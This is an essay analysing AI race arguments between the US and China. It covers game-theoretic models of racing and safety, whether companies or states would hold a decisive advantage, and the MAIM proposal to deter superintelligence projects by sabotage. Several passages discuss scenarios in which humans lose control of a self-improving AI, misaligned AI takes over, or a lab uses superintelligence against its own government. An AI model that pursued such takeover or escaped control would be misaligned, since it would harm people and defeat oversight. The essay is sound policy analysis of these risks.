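Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved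 itself very rapidly.

He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the country that came second. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. China could come first, because it builds power plants far faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. A dictator with superintelligence might then rule forever, because robot soldiers and police wouldn't overthrow him.

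Safety is a large part of this argument. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to go fast now partly so that it can slow down later. If it were only two months ahead of China, he expects that it would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of being overtaken. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to check its systems. Once it was clear that China had lost, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for not pursuing superintelligence.

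Later versions differ mostly in emphasis. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses on securing a national project, and says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs already. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies can avoid a neck-and-neck race by gaining a commanding lead. In the better scenario the lead is 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

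Politicians tend to leave out the part about slowing down later. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Elgan's *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (2026). The article also quotes Chris Coons, a Democratic senator who also thinks American safety depends on winning. Thiessen's Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) gives a reason for such alarm. During the Cold War, the United States could catch up in missiles by building them faster. Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, says in the column that a country with self-improving AI might pull away for good. Brose's company sells AI weapons, but his point about catching up is reasonable and deserves an answer.

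### What the case assumes

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the argument apart in *Against racing to AGI*. A country that races to AGI, as they understand it, avoids slowing its own labs and tries to slow its rivals. They find four assumptions behind the advice that a country should do this:

- AGI, or some other very powerful kind of AI, is technically feasible soon.
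- Anyone who controls AGI while competitors don't has a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Someone else is racing to AGI, or probably will.

The feasibility assumption looks stronger than it did a few years ago because, as Rendall and colleagues note, experts now expect AGI to arrive sooner. The evidence that others are racing is strong for companies and much weaker for states.

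Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the case for racing as an argument from national self-interest. To argue that the United States *morally* ought to race, an advocate would also have to assume that an American victory is much better for the world. People who defend racing often move between the national and moral arguments without noticing that they have switched from one state's interests to humanity's.

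None of the four assumptions mentions companies. This omission matters most for the claim about a decisive strategic advantage, because companies are building the systems that are supposed to provide it.

### Who would hold a decisive strategic advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined it as enough technological and other superiority for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competition over AI is a race only if something like this is at stake, because a race has a finishing line. Countries compete over economic growth, for instance, but there is no GDP race. If AI gives no such advantage, the country that comes second can also catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

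Rendall and colleagues doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. Suppose AI capabilities came in numbered levels. A country with level-30 AI might dominate a rival with level 15 but not one with level 29, so the leader would need a long lead. Long leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs. Most estimates put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. Very rapid self-improvement might still create a large gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence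 would struggle to overcome.

Even if all these doubts are mistaken, the advantage might not go to a government. If an American company built the first superintelligence, that company's executives and engineers would be the ones giving it instructions. An advocate of racing who says "America" would have won needs to explain how the American government would come to control the system.

Aschenbrenner does explain the move from companies to a state, a translation in Singer's sense. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies rather than outright nationalization. He thinks it would be absurd for Washington to let a startup build such a weapon alone, and warns that a chief executive might then be able to "literally coup the US government".

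The translation is a forecast, though, and little time remains for it to come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check on his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he expected. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step a government project could prevent China from reproducing. Software that helps a model with longer tasks wouldn't be such a step, since a few engineers at the author's startup built an effective version in a few months.

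The government would also have to step in at the right time. It would have trouble justifying the expense before anyone believes in superintelligence, but if it waits until the system works, it may be too late, because an executive whose AI could disarm China could presumably also defy the government's legal orders.

Even if the government does get control in time, that control would rest with a small number of people rather than with "America" as a whole. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup far more likely. Aschenbrenner replies that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the US military in check, whereas the special governance arrangements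 of AI labs collapsed when first tested. He has a point about the labs, but the American institutions he trusts have always depended on officers and officials who could refuse orders, and the robot soldiers that worry him in a dictatorship would be just as obedient in a democracy.

Some people who favor racing take this danger seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

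### A race between "teams"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which *n* teams each try to build the first very powerful AI. The model does not specify whether the teams are companies or countries.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

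A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses

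*s* = µ / (*en*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

To see why, take two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, so that each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because the winning AI has an even chance of working and the team gets nothing from a rival's success. So it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point likelier, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, and the team stays at 0.5. With five teams, each would have won anyway only one time in five, so the added danger reduces its expected payoff by much less. Each team therefore keeps cutting safety until its level is 0.2.

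Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
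| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information do neither. Adding teams also raises the risk in every case in the table except one, where skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

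The model defines the chance of disaster as whatever safety the winner gave up, so its percentages aren't forecasts. Its value is in showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

### If the teams are companies, and if they are countries

As remedies, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between "nations and groups" and merging teams. A model can leave open what a team is, but anyone who applies it to the real world has to decide, and the numbers depend on that decision.

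In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five companies near the frontier in the United States and one in China. That makes four to six teams if each company is a team, or two if each country is. At full enmity with no information, the modeled risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A writer who pictures two countries when five companies are racing will therefore understate the risk.

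Enmity changes in the other direction. If one American lab beats another, the loser's executives may lose a fortune, but they get the same new medicines as everybody else, so their enmity should be well below 1. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world may have an enmity near 1. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some politicians sound close to that preference. Bessent also said that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

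A national project like Aschenbrenner's would reduce the number of teams and possibly increase the enmity between them. When teams have no information, the risk depends only on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*). Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run a 50 percent risk. If their governments merged them into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk would still be 50 percent. So merging teams is good advice only if it doesn't turn commercial competitors into national enemies.

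A company and a country also have different payoffs from a disaster. A company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment, unless the disaster is bad enough to reach them personally, while a government should care about every citizen who is harmed. Unlike a company, a government can change the payoffs of the teams inside its borders, for example by fining the ones that cut corners.

### Two companies and their governments

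An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two companies, one in each of two countries, can each be careful or fast. Each company's own payoff is:

| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. A company gets 4 instead of 3 by going fast against a careful competitor, and 2 instead of 1 by going fast against a fast one. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

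Now suppose each government wants its own company to do well but also counts harm to the public. The public in each country loses 2 if one company is fast, whichever company it is, and 2.5 if both are. Subtracting those losses gives each government's payoff:

| | The other country's company is careful | The other country's company is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own company careful | 3 | −1 |
| Own company fast | 2 | −0.5 |

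The governments are in an assurance game, in which each side's best reply is to match the other's restraint or defection. Rousseau's stag hunt is an example, and some writers on AI call this kind of game a trust dilemma. If the other country's company is careful, a government wants its own to be careful too, because its payoff is then 3 rather than 2. If the other company is fast, the government slightly prefers its own to be fast as well, for a payoff of −0.5 rather than −1.

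So two companies can be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are not. It is slippage to argue that the governments must race because the companies can't stop by themselves. Each government can fine its own company 1.5 for going fast, an option the companies lack. Against a careful competitor, a company would then get 2.5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast competitor, it would get 0.5 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Both companies would be careful, since each would do better that way whatever the other did.

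A government that imposed the fine alone would end up with −1, so it needs some confidence that the other government will do the same. With these payoffs, care is the better choice if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other country's company will be careful.

The game changes again if the public loses 3.5 when both companies are fast. Each government then gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would get by choosing care, so care is best whatever the other country does. But if a government ignores the public loss, perhaps because its officials hear mostly from the company, its payoffs are the same as the company's and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

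The size of the danger matters less here than the extra harm a second fast company would do. In this example, that extra harm has to be more than 1 for care to be the best reply to a fast rival. Suppose one fast company is enough to ruin both countries, so the loss is 100 whether one or both are fast. Against a careful rival, a government would want its company to be careful. Against a fast rival, it would get −99 with a careful company and −98 with a fast one, so it would still race. Someone who wants a country to hold back whatever its rival does therefore has to show not just that superintelligence might kill everyone, but that a second racer would make catastrophe appreciably more likely or worse.

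### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar change for two states. They begin by modeling the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 3 if neither state races, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only the other state races and 2 if both race.

They first cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Misaligned AI might take over, or people might misuse well-behaved AI, start a war to stop a rival, or gradually hand over so much to machines that they lose control. Better technical alignment would directly address only the first of these. Racing also leaves less time for that work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

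Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring further benefits. The result is an assurance game.

They ask readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs and not the exact numbers, which is fair, but the racing side disputes that order. After the first two changes, a state that races still never does worse than one that doesn't. Against a restrained rival it gets 3 either way, and against a racing rival it gets 1 instead of 0. Only the last change makes restraint the better reply to restraint, and it assumes that the states will cooperate productively once they stop racing. Someone who expects a sullen truce with China might leave the payoff for mutual restraint at 3. Restraint would still be the better reply if racing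 alone were worth slightly less than 3, so the argument can do without the assumption, but it then depends heavily on how doubtful the decisive advantage is.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman try to defeat the racing argument with its own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

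On those premises, an American project would have to overcome three dangers to win. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. If the project survived, its builders could easily lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual improvement would let other states keep up or intervene, and control methods are most likely to fail during a sudden leap. If the builders kept control, they might end up ruling their own country.

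In their illustrative payoffs, two states get 10 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. They also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from most civilian AI work, since the project would need enormous data centers and wouldn't yet be part of the economy.

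That last expectation fits a secret government project better than the present race. Frontier companies sell their models to the public and use similar chips and staff to build the next ones. A state that agreed not to build superintelligence would have to separate permitted from prohibited work inside companies whose products millions of its citizens use.

Katzke and Futerman assign the payoffs to "the state", which is less careful than their earlier discussion of concentrated power, where they distinguish a project leader or a faction of officials from everyone else in the country. In the game, all these people share a single payoff. Most citizens would think it terrible if a successful project ended their democracy, but the person who ended up in charge might want exactly that. If that person decides whether to race, the payoff of 2 for racing alone could be far too low, and the game might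 become a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman are more careful about the difference between a state and humanity. Suppose the United States thinks it would run a 10 percent risk of losing control if it built superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination no better than losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10 is less than 20. For humanity, though, losing control is worse, since people can survive under a foreign power. Katzke and Futerman don't ask governments to take humanity's point of view. They think national self-interest is enough for cooperation, provided governments recognize how dangerous a race would be to themselves.

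### *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

The payoffs in those two papers are illustrative, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate theirs from a formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

A safe win is worth 1. Four other quantities determine the result: how far ahead one state is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the technology is, and *C*, the harm from losing control. If *C* is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. *C* was a useful addition to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a disaster could be no worse than a hated rival's success.

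For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Best choice for each state |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the other does (an assurance game) |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

Greater uncertainty favors pausing, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning. Doubling the uncertainty in the formula lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

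In the model, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival if *C* is above 8.9, and a government that took extinction seriously would surely put it higher than that. But this result depends on an unusual idea of a pause. In the evenly matched case, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and with perfectly safe AI. If both pause, one of them eventually builds safe superintelligence anyway, so pausing here is closer to proceeding very carefully than to halting. If pausing meant certain defeat, racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large *C* was, because the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent either way. The two governments choosing between −99 and −98 face the same problem.

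The model also has an awkward result for unequal states. Suppose one state leads by slightly more than its rival could gain from cutting corners, and *C* is 2. The leader will pause, but its rival will race, because racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

They argue that states are coming to see losing control as more damaging, which would bring a stable pause closer. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the international safety summits of 2023 and 2024. They admit that public concern doesn't necessarily become policy, but they are too quick to treat the government measures of those years as a continuing trend. Trump had revoked Biden's order more than a year before the paper appeared. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors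 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The paper therefore isn't an entirely independent check on *Against racing to AGI*, though that doesn't make its mathematics wrong.

The authors acknowledge that they treat each nation as a rational actor. In reality, they write, people inside a nation play "nested games", and a party facing an election may prefer a quick success to the country's long-term interest. They don't apply the point to companies, though they could. When a state in the model decides to pause, its labs stop at once. An actual government would have to get a law past the companies that expected to lose money from it. Those companies would also have their own values of *C*, possibly much lower than the public's. A RAND model from the same year, which Roussel and colleagues mention, includes what AI earns before AGI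 arrives. Most of those earnings go to companies, so including them is one way to bring company interests into a calculation about states.

### What an advocate of racing can reply

An advocate of racing can accept that the states are in an assurance game, because the best response to a racing rival in that game is to race. Arguments for mutual restraint will not persuade American officials if they are convinced that China will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think that nobody could be that certain, and that American racing would make Chinese racing more likely.

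The advocate can add that states would find it unusually hard to trust each other's restraint. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and compares it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. Those agreements left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a state that cheated for a few months might gain an unbeatable lead. *The Manhattan Trap* is vulnerable to this reply. Its one-in-nine threshold depends on a state doing only slightly worse by holding back alone than by joining the race. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 58 percent confident that its rival would hold back too, and it would need better inspections to reach that confidence.

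Amodei replies that an even race is the worst kind. He told ChinaTalk that he still worries about racing, but that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. He wants to restrict China's access to chips so that the democracies have time to spare. The model of Roussel and colleagues partly supports this, since a state with a lead becomes willing to pause at a lower value of *C*. But the state behind becomes less willing to pause, and chip controls are likely to convince it that it is in a race.

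How much a country would have to give up for safety also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps one or two percent. If that is roughly right, even a government committed to racing could accept those rules. The estimate covers ordinary regulation, not a pause by the United States alone.

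The headline of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), like the speech against a pause, treats one company's proposal as a loss for its country, although OpenAI and Google would probably be the first to benefit if Anthropic slowed down.

The difference between a company's position and its country's also complicates the promise to use a national lead for safety. The United States could be two years ahead of China while its best lab was only two weeks ahead of the next American one. That lab's chief executive would be much more concerned with the two-week lead than the two-year one. Aschenbrenner recognizes that the labs would have to coordinate to use any of the national lead for safety, which is one of his reasons for wanting the government to take over. Politicians who want the lead but leave the labs to compete have no comparable way to use it for safety.

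## Can states deter each other when companies build the AI?

Aschenbrenner's plan for a long American lead works only if China doesn't stop the United States first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect China to try. They think any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage could persuade every side to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

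### How MAIM would work

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control and endangers everyone if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they don't know which will happen.

States would threaten a series of escalating attacks. A state might start by secretly corrupting a project's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the smaller attacks gives the other side a chance to back down before the larger ones.

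The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, calls such a recursion the most plausible way for a country to turn a small lead into dominance, and also a plausible way for it to lose control.

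Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work because AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A lab could protect itself, but doing so would slow it down. They want states to tell each other what would provoke an attack, avoid heavily fortifying their projects, and eventually allow inspections.

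Under MAD, each side holds back because the other could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has the dangerous technology. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses Cold War logic, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

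### From a company's project to a government's order

Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about states, although they mention that corporations are financing "AI Manhattan Projects". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more explicit that he is simplifying when he treats the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions". He considers this somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. He still thinks the assumption is reasonable in some cases, because the US government would probably get more involved once China began attacking.

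The deterrence argument has to rely mostly on that forecast to translate, in Singer's sense, between levels of analysis. For a Chinese threat to stop an American project peacefully, Chinese intelligence has to find out what a company is doing, and China's leaders have to threaten the American government. American leaders then have to believe the threat, decide to give in, and stop the company in time. The same steps apply with the countries reversed.

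Critics have attacked most of these steps, but few of their objections concern companies. One test is whether an objection would disappear if each government owned all its labs. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks or may lack, and the objections based on them would all remain under government ownership.

| Why nuclear deterrence works | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja on the same point |
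| --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to attack | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Each side can see missiles coming | Labs might hide or scatter their computers | Frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | Sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it |
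| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows if this would hold for AI | MAIM doesn't depend on striking back |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and labs can rebuild | Labs are vulnerable now, and protecting them would be slow and costly |
| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | People may lose control of AI | This danger gives even allies reason to worry about a recursion |
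| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet think in these terms | Norms will adapt, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some of these points criticize MAIM for not being MAD. The doubts about whether a state could detect a project and sabotage it are harder to answer.

### Seeing what a company is doing

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can find a large data center but can't show whether the chips inside are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold worries that a sudden advance could catch states off guard when they can see so little of each other's progress.

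David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that there is a clear line to watch for. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superintelligence.) Each new model speeds up a lab's researchers a little more, so no single step towards automated research may seem to justify an attack. He thinks a recursion could also be over before a foreign government could respond. He also finds the plan for inspections circular, because states would use the threat of attack to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when an attack was justified.

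Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. This is a fair point about vagueness, but a recursion is harder to detect than a blackout because hardly anyone outside the lab can see it.

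Private ownership makes some of this easier. Companies sell their models to the public, describe their plans to investors and lose staff to competitors, so they probably leak more than a secret military program would. But they also have reasons to exaggerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Sam Altman imagining a decade of research done in a year or a month. So several American companies openly intend to do what would trigger an attack on the United States. A Chinese analyst would have to decide whether Altman was describing a plan or attracting investment, and whether the American government was involved.

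### Making the threat believable

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. If sabotage can't prevent superintelligence, the attacker has to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

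Mazarr, summarizing an earlier critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters can reply that a modest attack might be enough. In an unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors even counts stealing a model as a form of maiming, since theft narrows the gap between the two countries.

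A threat also has to seem worth carrying out. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might still gamble that it could keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war, since the United States would want to avoid one too.

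Delaney notes that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are well outside current norms. Those norms may be weakening, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and striking a data center during a war is easier than starting a war over a training run.

Deterrence depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that would push a state towards attacking before its rival reached AGI. MAIM's supporters need officials to understand how powerful AI might be, but the newsletter Import AI infers from Burdette and Demelash's work that this understanding could also make officials more willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI program,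 such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They say that this danger comes from superintelligence itself, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, ask why a state would yield even to a believable threat. It would lose its program by halting it, just as it would if it carried on and was attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions.

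Distinguishing the company from its government gives a better answer to this argument. The argument fits a lab, which loses its program whether it stops or is attacked, but it fits a government much less well. A government that let an attack happen would also face casualties and a public demanding retaliation, and it could avoid both by ordering the lab to stop. It may therefore want to give in when the lab doesn't, and the outcome then depends on whether the lab obeys.

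### Allison and the Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison showed how much an analyst can miss by treating a government as a single actor. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), and at greater length in *Essence of Decision* (1971), he explained the October 1962 crisis three times, with a different model each time.

His rational actor model treats a government as one person choosing the best means to an end. On this account, President Kennedy's government compared diplomacy, an air strike, an invasion and other options, and chose a naval blockade because it put pressure on the Soviet Union without the United States firing the first shot. Writers on MAIM reason the same way.

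The organizational process model treats government action as the output of large organizations following routines. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage and in a layout that American analysts recognized. A single person who wanted to keep a secret wouldn't have done both. Allison attributed the inconsistency to different organizations following their own habits, and said the builders in Cuba put up missile sites as they always had. Kennedy had similar trouble with his own navy. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how the navy would intercept Soviet ships, Anderson reportedly held up the navy's manual and told him it was all in there.

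A lab could drift into a recursion in much the same way. Its teams might hand one experiment after another to AI agents to save time, without anyone deciding to automate the whole process. Sabotage could also begin without a decision at the top. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in MAIM's favor that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when the stakes are low. But if an American lab detected one of these intrusions, the US government might mistake it for the first step of a deliberate campaign.

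Allison's governmental politics model explains a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. In a MAIM crisis, people outside government would also take part in the bargaining. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had photographs from his own government's reconnaissance planes. In a MAIM crisis, a president who wanted to know whether China's accusation was true would have to ask the accused company, whose executives would have a lot of money at stake in the answer.

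Stephen Krasner replied to Allison in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents matter far more than Allison's account of bargaining allows, because they choose the senior officials and can overrule them. His argument is a good defense of treating the American government as one actor in a crisis, but it doesn't extend to companies, since a president doesn't appoint the chief executive of OpenAI.

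### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Waltz, whose three images appeared at the start, and the political scientist Scott Sagan debated whether real organizations behave as deterrence theory predicts. Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, while Sagan thought it would make nuclear war more likely because military organizations would control the weapons.

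Sagan argued that deterrence works for a new nuclear state only if its rivals don't attack while it is building its weapons, it builds forces that can survive an attack, and it avoids accidents. He doubted that armed forces could meet these conditions without firm civilian control, because they tend to favor striking early and to protect their own routines. The United States Navy was slow to accept missile submarines, which became the safest part of the American arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from California because the test was already scheduled.

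Waltz could accept that organizations are clumsy and self-interested. He argued that nuclear weapons make the penalty for a mistake so obvious and so large that even clumsy organizations take care. In his view, leaders can be deterred without being especially rational or certain that the enemy would retaliate, as long as they can't rule out losing a few cities. Sagan's near-accidents could also count as evidence for Waltz, since none of them led to a nuclear war. China kept control of its weapons through the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, when its government was far from a unitary actor.

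If Waltz is right, MAIM's supporters have a strong reply to the objection about companies. They only have to show that the people who could stop a project would be frightened enough to do it, even if the United States is not a unitary actor. Lab executives live in the country that China would attack. If war were a real possibility, the president, the courts and the labs might find it easy to agree to stop the project.

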